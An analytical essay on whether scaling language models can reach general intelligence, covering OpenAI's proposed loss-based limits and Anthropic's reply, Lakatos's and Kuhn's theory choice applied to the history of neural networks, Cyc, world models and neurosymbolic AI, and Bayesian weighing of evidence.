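OpenAI released these figures to support a proposal. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits that none will cross until they can monitor their models better, and suggests defining the limits partly by perplexity. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

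Pachocki argues that new abilities have tracked loss for years. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason in writing. Strong skills in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

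However, researchers matched all of these losses to abilities only after the fact. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted it. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had already shown that such forecasts work for some abilities and not others. The company successfully predicted the model's score on a set of programming problems from much smaller training runs. But on a test of whether models judge a past decision by its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed that trend.

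Pachocki now expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the recent rate, or in almost three years at the earlier one. The forecast is too vague to be proved wrong, since some impressive capability will probably appear by then and could be counted as a success.

Kaplan, who co-wrote the original scaling law and was by then Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it measures a model before reinforcement learning and so leaves out everything that later training adds. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the figures. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the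 Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 sooner than o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure, and that capping it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which also has safety problems.

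The table supports Pachocki more than it first seems to. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 reasoned at length before answering, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of loss. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. From GPT-4o to o3, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning added 22 points with almost no change in loss. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, each gain of about five points on Epoch's index has gone with a doubling of the length of task that a model can usually complete. If Anthropic's version has similar units, the fall in loss corresponds to about a fourfold increase in task length, and the other changes to about a twentyfold increase.

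Pachocki had named the omission of reasoning as a weakness of perplexity, so the two scientists disagree less than the headlines suggest. Neither doubts that loss will keep falling or that it matters. But their exchange shows that the field's most reliable trend is in loss rather than ability. thezvi points out that OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. So for much of the time between those two models, abilities were improving faster while loss was nearly flat.

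Part of the flatness may come from a change in how OpenAI cuts text into tokens. The change began with GPT-4o, and OpenAI's graph may not correct for it. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the new ones were 3% longer on average, an equally good model would show a loss about 3% higher. That could hide an improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it would not explain the gap between GPT-4o and o3, which came after the change.

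The gains from reinforcement learning have a much shorter record, and nobody knows how far they will go. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that they might be a one-time benefit. Companies had spent little on reinforcement learning, so they could increase that spending very quickly until it matched what they spent on the earlier stage of training. After that, it could grow only as fast as their total budgets.

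Progress did not slow when expected, however. Naam cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano explain the speedup in ways that do not come from the scaling law of 2020. METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speedup by October 2026, while Imas and Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

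### Whether abilities add up to general intelligence

Even a capability index that rose in a straight line would not show how far away AGI was. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum essay, argues that such scores rank models correctly but don't show how much better one is than another. Similarly, the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The essay also suggests that when two indexes accelerate together, as in 2024, they may share a measurement fault rather than confirm each other.

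Notes from the Circus goes further and doubts that intelligence is a quantity at all. Supporters of scaling could accept that intelligence is a loose collection of abilities and still expect language models to acquire every one of them. But they would need evidence that the list of missing abilities is getting shorter. A rising average score is not enough, because it can rise for years while one important ability does not improve.

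Naam's figures suggest that the benchmarks miss something in ordinary work. At Google, agents complete 80% of research tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the figure is about 16 minutes after an adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the capability index are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Some of the gap arises because METR times general programmers, and a specialist who already knows the job may be up to ten times faster. Even if the full factor of ten applied, agents would still fall short by a factor of three or four, which a year of rapid progress could close. The gap is therefore more a reason for caution about timing than evidence that scaling will fail.

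### Trends and missing ingredients

Many sceptics accept all the trend curves but still expect scaling to fall short. According to Transformer, they are convinced that evolution gave the human mind some basic ingredient that training on text cannot recreate. They expect the trends to hold until models face tasks that need that ingredient.

The loss curve could easily stay smooth even if models lacked such an ingredient. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on it, and that the loss on those tokens is 5 without it and 1 with it. The average loss would differ by only 0.004, and OpenAI's models improved by that much about every ten weeks even in the slow years. The sceptics' position is therefore consistent with everything in the scaling record, but it would also be consistent with almost any future record unless they name the ingredient and the tasks that require it.

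Reinforcement learning looks like a missing ingredient that developers have already found, since it gave o3 abilities that GPT-4o lacked at the same loss. Supporters of scaling could answer that a large enough model would have gained those abilities without it. OpenAI may be able to test this. If the 10-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is typical, an ordinary model would match o3's score of 149 at a loss of about 0.84, though two models are too few for a reliable estimate. OpenAI now has models with a loss below 0.8. It could train one of these to follow instructions and answer directly, without training it to reason, and see whether it reaches 149. If it fell well short, reinforcement learning supplied something that scale alone did not.

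Sutton and LeCun think current models still lack the ability to learn a new job from little experience. Experimenters could test for this ability by taking several models that differ only in scale, giving each the same reinforcement learning, and measuring how much practice each needs to learn an unfamiliar job. Suppose a person needs 40 hours. If three successive models need 1,000, 500 and 250 hours, supporters of scaling can reasonably forecast that a later one will match the person. If the models need 1,000, 900 and 880 hours, the second improvement is a fifth of the first, and if that pattern continues, even much larger models will need at least 875 hours. A smaller system with a new design that needed only 100 hours would then be strong evidence for the sceptics, even if its loss were worse.

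## Judging a research programme by its record over time

Researchers also judge rival approaches by what their supporters have promised and delivered over time, and by how they have explained the difference. Seen this way, an approach is a research programme, made up of a core conviction, the adjustable assumptions around it and the work it inspires. In the 1960s and 1970s the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos described how scientists choose between such programmes. They had physics and astronomy in mind, but AI researchers have borrowed ideas from both philosophers.

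### Kuhn's five values

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn writes that scientists want a theory to be accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful, meaning that it leads to new findings.

People who share these values can still choose differently, partly because each value is vague. Copernicus's system explained more simply than the old Earth-centred one why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, but calculating a planet's position took about as much work in both. The values can also conflict. The Earth-centred system fitted the physics of the day much better, so an astronomer who cared most about consistency had a good reason to keep it.

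Both difficulties arise with AGI. One can call a language model simple because of its training rule or very complicated because of its billions of parameters. Researchers can also favour different approaches without being irrational. One who cares most about scope will favour language models, which can do far more kinds of task than any rival, while one who cares most about consistency with what biologists know of animals, which learn without reading, may favour world models.

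Critics have accused Kuhn of leaving theory choice without any factual basis. The philosopher John Norton calls Kuhn's paper "deeply flawed" in seminar notes for the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011*. For AGI, Kuhn's five criteria are better at explaining disagreements than at settling them. Fruitfulness is the most promising of the five, because whether an approach has led to new findings is largely a matter of record.

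### Lakatos's method

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, made something close to fruitfulness the main test of a research programme. As Branahl (2024) summarises the method in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, a programme has a hard core of convictions that its members will not give up and a protective belt of supporting assumptions that they are willing to change. When a prediction fails, members keep the core and change something in the belt. The rule against changing the core is called the negative heuristic, and the guidance on how to develop the belt is called the positive heuristic.

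Such changes are legitimate, but some are better than others. A change is theoretically progressive if the new version predicts something that the old one did not, and empirically progressive if at least some of the new predictions come true. A programme is degenerating if its members only explain results after the event, including results that researchers in a rival programme predicted and found first.

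The standard example is Newton's theory of gravity. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found Neptune close to its calculated position. They later proposed another unseen planet to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the discrepancy. The two proposals were equally reasonable at the time, and only the later record distinguishes them.

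Lakatos thought that every theory faces an "ocean of anomalies" from the start, so failures alone count for little against it. The same is true of AI, where every approach fails at something. But a programme that aims to build a machine makes different predictions from one that aims to explain the planets. In AI, the closest equivalent to the new facts that Lakatos wanted a programme to predict is an ability that its supporters forecast before any system had it.

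The verdict also depends on how the programme's core is stated. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, apply Lakatos to the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. Tiny changes to a picture can fool such a network but not a person. Some critics treat this as a refutation, but Doerig and colleagues treat it as a clue to what the next network needs, and they judge the programme "highly progressive". However, they work within the programme themselves, and they state its core as the idea that neural networks are a good language for expressing theories about the brain, which hardly any experiment could count against.

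### The perceptron controversy

The best-documented case in AI is the early history of neural networks. Olazaran (1991) reconstructed it in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, partly from interviews with the people involved. Rosenblatt's Mark 1 perceptron had 400 input units in a square grid, 512 intermediate units that were each connected to up to 40 inputs, and eight output units. Training could change only the connections to the output units. If any setting of those connections sorted the training examples correctly, Rosenblatt's training rule was guaranteed to find one in a finite number of steps. Rosenblatt hoped for much more, and *Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy* attributes to him the forecast that perceptrons might one day explore other planets.

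Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT set out to show what such machines could not do, and published *Perceptrons* in 1969. The simplest failure involves an output unit that reads two inputs directly, each either 0 or 1, and should fire when exactly one of them is on. Suppose it fires when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of their connections, and θ is a threshold. To fire for either input alone, it needs w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. To stay silent when both are off, it needs θ ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, so the unit wrongly fires when both are on. An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the total.

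Rosenblatt's machine did have intermediate units, but each could read only part of the grid. Minsky and Papert proved that to tell whether the number of active inputs is odd or even, at least one unit must read the whole grid. They also showed that units which each read only a small area cannot tell whether a drawing is all in one piece. A long drawing in two pieces shows why. Changing either end can join the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces again. No unit reads both ends, so each change adds a fixed amount to the total. Each must be enough by itself to push the total over the threshold. Together they push it higher still, so the perceptron classifies the drawing as connected when it is not.

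These proofs are correct, but they cover only perceptrons with one layer of adjustable connections. For networks with more layers, the case that turned out to matter most, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement.

Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks were finished. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, says that he and Minsky had demonstrated "something much less than this", and that more than half of the book was about things perceptrons could do. He admits that some hostility lay behind the research, and that part of the drive came from seeing money and effort go into applications he considered misguided. He also recalls that even after years of work on perceptrons, he and Minsky sometimes needed years more to prove an intuition about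 these very simple machines or to find that it was seriously flawed.

Rosenblatt's side had answers at the time. His colleague David Block pointed out that people cannot see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either, and called the one-layer machine a "temporary handhold" on the way to better ones. Bernard Widrow, who built similar networks at Stanford, thought the theorems irrelevant because his group's networks were already more complicated. These answers were only half convincing, because researchers knew that extra layers would help but had no good way to train them.

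Olazaran shows that the programme was in trouble well before 1969. By the mid-1960s Widrow had moved towards signal processing, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute had dropped neural networks to work on Shakey, a mobile robot that reasoned with symbols. Minsky and Papert's arguments were already circulating. Olazaran concludes that their results did not compel the field to abandon neural networks, and that symbolic AI won largely because it had stronger allies, including funding agencies and the digital computer. This argument is persuasive about the theorems but less so about the whole episode, because the lack of a training method was a real failure. More allies would not have fixed it, although more money might have shortened the search.

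Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. A few researchers, such as Teuvo Kohonen and Stephen Grossberg, continued the work through the 1970s, mostly studying memory and the brain. In that decade Paul Werbos worked out a method for training networks with several layers, but met resistance to using it for neural networks.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a method of the same kind, backpropagation, and this time it attracted attention. It replaces each unit's all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a slight change in any connection changes the final error slightly. The training program then uses calculus to find each connection's effect on the error, working back layer by layer from the output, and adjusts all the connections. One small network learned the two-input problem above after 2,232 training steps. Papert wondered whether to be impressed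 that it had learned at all or that it had taken so long.

AlexNet's result in the 2012 ImageNet contest for labelling photographs persuaded most of the doubters. None of its first five guesses was right for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. It had several layers, trained by backpropagation on 1.2 million labelled pictures, and ran on two graphics chips made for video games.

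In Lakatos's terms, the programme's core idea, that a network of simple units can become intelligent by adjusting its connections, hardly changed between 1958 and 2012. Most of the changes were in the protective belt, which included the number of layers, the training rule, the amount of data and the hardware. The change in 1986 was progressive because it implied that networks would learn tasks that had been impossible for a one-layer perceptron, and they did. But somebody applying Lakatos's method in 1975 would have found few new predictions and a rival that seemed to be thriving, and would probably have called the programme degenerating. Olazaran adds in a later article that, after the revival, people rewrote the official history of the dispute.

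### Dreyfus, Cyc and symbolic AI

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had criticised symbolic AI since the 1960s, and in the 1992 edition of his best-known book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he called it a degenerating programme in Lakatos's sense. It had begun with impressive results in small artificial worlds, such as a table of toy blocks, then stalled when researchers tried to extend them to ordinary life. Dreyfus argued that common sense requires more than a store of facts, because a person also has to know which facts matter at the moment. If a programmer writes rules for that, the machine needs further rules for when to apply them, and so on without end.

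Cyc was a large-scale test of the opposite view. Douglas Lenat started it in Texas in 1984 to give a computer the everyday knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because everyone has it. Staff entered facts and rules by hand in a logical language. Lenat expected Cyc to eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest mainly by reading, and in the late 1980s he hoped this would happen in the mid-1990s. By 2017, after well over a thousand person-years of work, Cyc held more than 20 million entries but still had not reached that point.

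Lenat's forecast was good by Lakatos's standard because it was specific enough to be proved wrong. When it failed, Lenat's project responded mostly by adding more entries. Language models then learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without anybody entering it, so a rival approach achieved the success Lenat had predicted. Cyc did find commercial uses, and people can trace its conclusions step by step. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus proposed combining it with language models, which are harder to check.

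Dreyfus seems to have been right about Cyc, but his criticism does not fit all of symbolic AI. Proof checkers such as Lean belong to the same tradition and have become more important, because mathematics has exact rules and nobody has to decide by common sense which of them apply. Dreyfus also did not identify the approach that would win, since he doubted that the neural networks of the time would reach general intelligence either.

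Neural networks in 1975 and Cyc in 1995 had similar records of great promises followed by years of disappointment, but they faced different kinds of obstacle. Olazaran borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's distinction between a weak point that holds back a whole technology and a "critical problem", which is the same weak point once someone has defined it in a way that can be solved. Neural network researchers had a narrow gap to fill, a way to train several layers, while Cyc needed more knowledge and nobody knew how much would be enough. This contrast is clearer in hindsight, since nobody in 1969 knew that a training method existed. Still, it is worth asking the members of any stalled programme whether they can name the missing piece and say what they will be able to do once they have it.

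### Feyerabend's objection

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend raised the main objection to Lakatos's method in 1975. The method sets no time limit, so supporters of a failing programme can always reply, in words that Branahl quotes, "why not wait a bit longer?" Adding a time limit would not help much, because any figure would be arbitrary. For example, a limit of 15 years from 1969 would have ended work on neural networks two years before backpropagation.

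Lakatos accepted much of this. He denied that science has any "instant rationality" and thought that a clear verdict comes only with hindsight. In his view, people could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its poor record. Whether they should keep working on it is a separate question. Feyerabend could answer that a method which allows every choice is no guide. But honest record-keeping does stop supporters from presenting an explanation they thought of afterwards as a success, and anyone deciding what to fund would want to know the difference.

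Neural networks are also a selected example, since few people remember the programmes that stalled and never recovered. The recovery of neural networks shows that a judgement that a programme is degenerating can be wrong, but it does not show that such judgements are usually wrong.

Branahl proposes a third category, the stagnant programme, which is neither progressing nor degenerating because nothing is happening that would allow a judgement. It must meet four conditions:

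- Its own members admit that the lack of experimental progress has gone on too long.
- No promising rival is making progress on the same problems.
- The cause is a limit outside the members' control, such as the cost of equipment, and the theory itself is not at fault.
- The problem is still important enough for many people to go on working on it.

Branahl gives no number of years, since patience varies between fields and "whatever one postulates, Feyerabend wins".

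The new category would not have protected neural networks. In 1975 they might have met the third condition, because computers were slow and data was scarce, but they would have failed the second, because symbolic AI was making progress. Cognitive architectures and brain emulation would fail the second condition today because of language models, even if their main problem is a lack of money or computing power. Branahl drew up the conditions with fundamental physics in mind, where a stalled theory may have no serious competitor. In AI, a successful rival can also cause the stall by attracting the money and the students.

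### Scaled language models

As of 2026, language models have the strongest record of any approach, but how much of that record was predicted depends on what we take the programme's core claim to be. Suppose it is that a big enough predictor of text will become generally intelligent. Supporters of that claim correctly forecast that loss would fall with scale, but they mostly did not forecast which abilities would appear when.

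They also later added several ingredients, including training on human ratings, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, written-out reasoning, and tools such as a program that runs code. Rivals had advocated some of these first. Sutton had championed reinforcement learning for decades, and Marcus had argued for symbolic tools. If the core is defined this narrowly, part of the record fits Lakatos's description of degeneration, because supporters are taking credit for what a rival programme found.

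The programme's core could instead be a broader claim, that general learning methods keep improving as they get more computation. Reinforcement learning would then belong to the programme, and Amodei has described it that way. But the broader claim is harder to refute, and Sutton could accept it too.

However, the additions were more than patches, because they led to a new prediction that came true, which is what Lakatos meant by a progressive change. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it published curves showing that accuracy on contest mathematics rose steadily with the computation used for reinforcement learning and with the time the model spent thinking. The curves implied that more of both would help, and later models bore this out. The record would look worse if each remaining weakness, such as the inability to keep learning on the job, needed its own fix that improved nothing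 else.

### World models

The core idea of LeCun's programme is that a system should predict how an abstract summary of the world will change, and use those predictions to plan. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), with LeCun as a co-author, tested this on real robots in *V-JEPA 2*. They hid parts of clips from more than a million hours of internet video and trained a network to predict a summary of the missing parts. They then trained a second network on 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how a summary changes after an action.

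The system starts with a picture of the goal. At each step it samples 800 possible actions, predicts a summary of each result, and measures how far that summary is from the summary of the goal. It then samples again around the best actions, for ten rounds in all. The robot carries out the chosen action and the process repeats, taking about 16 seconds per action.

The tests used robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. The comparison system, Octo, learned by imitating recorded actions. Each figure in the table comes from 20 trials.

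| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grip a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grip a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These results are a success for the programme. LeCun argued for this design in 2022, and a robot using it later handled objects in unfamiliar rooms without training there. By comparison, a system that planned by generating video needed four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place task.

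The tasks were narrow, though. For picking and placing, the experimenters supplied two intermediate pictures as well as the final one, so they had done part of the planning themselves. This may be why the robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at gripping it when gripping was the whole task. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. They report that predictions get worse the further ahead the system looks because errors accumulate, which is also LeCun's complaint about language models.

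Longer plans are still the main difficulty. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) tested three world models on steering a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. When the models planned one basic movement at a time, the robot reached at most 1% of goals two cells away. Planning with learned sequences of movements raised success to 71% to 90% for goals one cell away, but success was only 3% to 11% for goals four cells away.

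In *LeWAM* (October 2026), Fu, Siebert and colleagues trained a network to predict the results of actions and propose good actions at the same time, so the planner starts with sensible candidates instead of random ones. They reported that success on simulated tasks with a lot of contact between objects rose from 28.6% with an earlier JEPA planner to 89.7%. When the goal was 100 steps away, success rose from 10.9% to 46.2%.

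It is unclear how much of this comes from planning with a world model. On four of the tasks, the network succeeded 86.7% of the time without planning, by carrying out the actions it proposed, and planning raised that rate further. Fu and colleagues did not use planning on physical robots, where the network succeeded in 30 of 90 trials. Two established methods that do not plan with a world model succeeded in 35 and 26, so no method was clearly best. The network had only about 17 million parameters, and they trained a separate copy for each task.

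Two other results from the same month are better evidence for the core. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes a model that succeeded only 0.3% of the time on one set of tasks because its summaries barely reflected the robot's actions. Training it to infer the action taken between two summaries raised success to 34.8%. The same change raised success by 30 percentage points on a different task, with goals twice as far ahead as in training. Lakatos approved of changes to the belt that, like this one, also help elsewhere.

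*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a world model. Adding one to a robot controller raised its success rate on four tasks with a physical arm from 45.0% to 73.8%. The gain was 36 percentage points on the two dynamic tasks and 21 on the two static ones, as one would expect if prediction helps most when things are moving. But controllers of this type usually start from a language model, so the result may support combining the two approaches rather than replacing one with the other.

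Not every improvement in this area is evidence for world models in general. In *CW-WAM* (2026), success at inserting a peg rose from 25% to 70%, but both versions had a world model, and the gain came from adding information about contact forces. All four tasks resembled the demonstrations the model had learned from. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) identifies the central question as whether predicted futures improve control when there is contact, conditions change or the task is long.

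The programme is progressive within robotics, because it has confirmed predictions and its repairs sometimes help with problems other than the ones they were made for. Its claim about general intelligence is almost untested. V-JEPA 2 can recognise and anticipate human actions in videos, and answer questions about videos when combined with a language model, but these systems have planned only physical movements, on real robots or in simulation.

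### Neurosymbolic systems

Supporters' early predictions matter most for neurosymbolic work, because so many systems now mix neural networks with symbols. Marcus has a fair claim to one. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that standard neural networks would have trouble applying a rule to unfamiliar cases, and he later urged researchers to add symbolic parts. Leading systems now write and run code and send proofs to a checker, neither of which supporters of scaling had emphasised in advance.

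The prediction, however, did not say which hybrid would work, on what task, or by what margin, so almost any successful hybrid could confirm it. Marcus's more definite statements have done less well. In March 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", a few years before language models began to prove famous theorems. He could reply that he meant reliability, and models do still make things up, but correctly forecasting a rival's failures would not give his own programme a new success.

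Chollet predicted more specifically that program search would solve the ARC puzzles. He was partly right, since systems that searched for or wrote programs led on those tests more than once. But Astra later did as well as such systems on the ARC-AGI-3 games without a harness that prompted it to write programs.

The neurosymbolic programme is neither clearly progressive nor clearly degenerating. Its supporters have often been right that symbols would help, but they have rarely predicted how much. They could improve that record by naming a task on which a particular hybrid will beat an ordinary network that uses ten times the computation, and predicting that the hybrid's lead will grow as the problems get longer.

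## Weighing fragmentary evidence with probabilities

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability theory that shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a hypothesis. It suits the dispute over AGI because it can handle weak evidence as well as decisive evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives a version that compares two hypotheses directly:

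P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

P(H₁) is the probability of the first hypothesis before we see the evidence E, P(H₁ | E) is its probability afterwards, and P(E | H₁) is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The new odds equal the starting odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H₁ is true than if H₂ is.

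### Two researchers and one result

Let H₁ be "current methods suffice" for AGI and H₂ be "an ingredient is missing". A sceptic gives H₁ a probability of 20%, and an optimist gives it 80%. A company then trains a larger language model with no new design, and finds that it needs half as much practice as its predecessor to learn an unfamiliar office job. Both researchers think this result had a 60% chance of happening if current methods suffice and a 30% chance if an ingredient is missing, so the likelihood ratio is 2. (All the numbers are invented.)

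The sceptic's odds were 20 to 80, or 1/4. Doubling them gives 1/2, a probability of 33%. The optimist's odds double from 4 to 8, a probability of 89%. If two more independent results of the same strength arrive, the odds double twice more, raising the sceptic's probability to 67% and the optimist's to 97%.

They started 60 percentage points apart and are now only 30 apart, but the optimist's odds are still 16 times the sceptic's. Evidence that both read in the same way multiplies both sets of odds by the same amount, so this ratio never changes, but enough evidence can make it unimportant. After ten such results both researchers would be above 99%, and a single result with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would have almost the same effect. A result would be decisive if every camp assigned it a likelihood ratio of that size.

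Bayes' rule also applies when a prediction fails. Failure to halve the practice time had a 40% chance under H₁ and a 70% chance under H₂, so it would have lowered the sceptic's probability for H₁ to 12.5% and the optimist's to 70%. Anyone who would count a success in favour of a hypothesis has to count the failure against it. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, accuses some supporters of string theory of forgetting this. They had expected experiments to find a new family of particles. The experiments did not, yet the string theorist Joe Polchinski still put the theory's probability at 98.5%. He could have been consistent, for instance by starting at 99.5% and judging the failure three times as likely if the theory was wrong. Bayes' rule cannot show that a starting probability of 99.5% was unreasonable.

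The formula can also account for Duhem's problem, that a failed test may be the fault of the test. Suppose the sceptic thinks there is a 50% chance that the company's test was faulty, and that a faulty test would produce a failure 95% of the time under either hypothesis. The sceptic's probability then falls from 20% to 17% after the disappointing result, instead of to 12.5%. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people can't just choose whichever auxiliary assumption helps their favourite hypothesis, because evidence can count for or against those assumptions too.

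### Results that add little or nothing

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the results are independent under each hypothesis. Suppose instead that the company had bought thousands of recordings of people learning office jobs, and that this purchase explains all three improvements. Once the first improvement has happened, each of the others has a probability of perhaps 95% if current methods suffice and 90% if they don't. Each later result then has a ratio of only 1.06. All three together have a ratio of about 2.2, and the sceptic reaches 36% instead of 67%.

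Results in AI often share causes, since the leading companies use similar methods and train on much of the same public text. Someone who reads about record scores on ten benchmarks may have learned of only one improvement in training.

The sceptic may also reject the likelihoods. Office work leaves plenty of written records to train on, so perhaps practice times would have halved even if an ingredient was missing. If the sceptic thinks the result equally likely either way, the sceptic's ratio is 1, and three such results leave the sceptic at 20%. The optimist, who still uses a ratio of 2, goes to 97%. The same evidence widens the gap between them from 60 percentage points to 77, though neither has made an arithmetic mistake. The steady fall in language models' loss is close to a real example, because a missing ingredient might hardly affect it.

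An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents a theorem that, as evidence accumulates, the probability of a false hypothesis very probably approaches zero. This requires results that the hypotheses predict differently, so simply waiting for more evidence may not be enough for the two researchers. Even a thousand results with a likelihood ratio of 1 would leave the sceptic's probabilities unchanged.

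### The many hypotheses inside "an ingredient is missing"

The sceptic's figure of 30% was also harder to justify than it looked, because "an ingredient is missing" combines several hypotheses. Sutton thinks current models lack the ability to keep learning, LeCun thinks they lack a world model, and the real gap might be something nobody has named. The probability of a result if an ingredient is missing is the average of its probabilities under each of these hypotheses, weighted by how plausible each hypothesis is. The table shows one way for the sceptic to arrive at 30%.

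| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of the result | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods suffice | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| Continual learning is missing | 40% | 10% | 11% |
| A world model is missing | 24% | 50% | 33% |
| Something unnamed is missing | 16% | 50% | 22% |

The result counts heavily against Sutton's hypothesis but makes the other two in the bundle more probable. The sceptic is now closer to the optimist's view, but also gives more weight to the vaguest hypothesis. If this happens several times, most of the sceptic's remaining doubt will depend on an ingredient that nobody can describe or test for.

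The 50% in the last row has no basis, since nobody can work out what an unnamed ingredient predicts. Changing it to 0% would raise the sceptic's final probability for "current methods suffice" to 43%, and changing it to 100% would lower it to 27%. *Inductive Logic* recommends comparing only the hypotheses that someone has stated and treating the answer, here 43%, as an upper limit. Evidence can therefore push the probability of a stated hypothesis close to zero whatever else may be true. But refuting every stated rival to "current methods suffice" would not prove it, because an unstated rival might fit the evidence better.

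The optimist's hypothesis is also vague, because it leaves open how much computation will be enough and which future additions would still count as current methods. Dawid and McCoy, in *Testability and Viability*, discuss a similar difficulty with cosmic inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. Physicists can test individual models of inflation, but they can build models to fit so many different observations that the success of one adds little support to the general idea.

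### Approaches that nobody has thought of

The unnamed ingredient is what philosophers call an unconceived alternative. Duhem saw the problem in the debate over whether light consists of particles or waves. An experiment that ruled out particles would not prove that light was a wave, because light might be something no physicist had yet imagined. Quantum theory later described light as neither, at least in the sense Duhem's contemporaries had in mind.

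The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes Kyle Stanford's historical argument for this possibility. Scientists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then to Newton's, and then to modern theories. Each time, the evidence available to supporters of the older theory also strongly supported the later one, which had not yet occurred to them. Kyle Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives as well.

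Many philosophers think the bare possibility of an unconceived alternative should not disturb anyone. Philip Kitcher replied to an earlier argument of this kind, "Give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) denies that the history of science shows there are missing alternatives in any particular field, but leaves defenders of a theory to show that there probably are none. According to *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”* (2025), the induction from this history covers all sciences and all periods. It is therefore a rough guide to any one of them, and AI is partly engineering.

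AI's own past is more relevant, and it gives Kyle Stanford some support. Somebody who listed the routes to AGI in 2010 would probably have left out the one that now leads, a network trained to predict the next piece of text. But that route was not entirely unconceived. In 2006 Hutter had launched a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, on the theory that compressing text well requires intelligence, and a program that predicts text well can also compress it well. So the field may have neglected the right idea rather than failed to conceive of it.

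The possibility of an unknown alternative is also less reason to doubt current methods in AI than to doubt an accepted theory in physics. If a new theory of gravity is right, the old one is wrong, but a new method that reached AGI cheaply would not show that language models could never have reached it. Unconceived approaches are therefore a good reason to doubt that scaling is the best route to AGI, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could work. Only the unnamed ingredient, to which the sceptic gave 16%, threatens "Current methods suffice". History suggests that this probability should be above zero, but doesn't show how high it should be.

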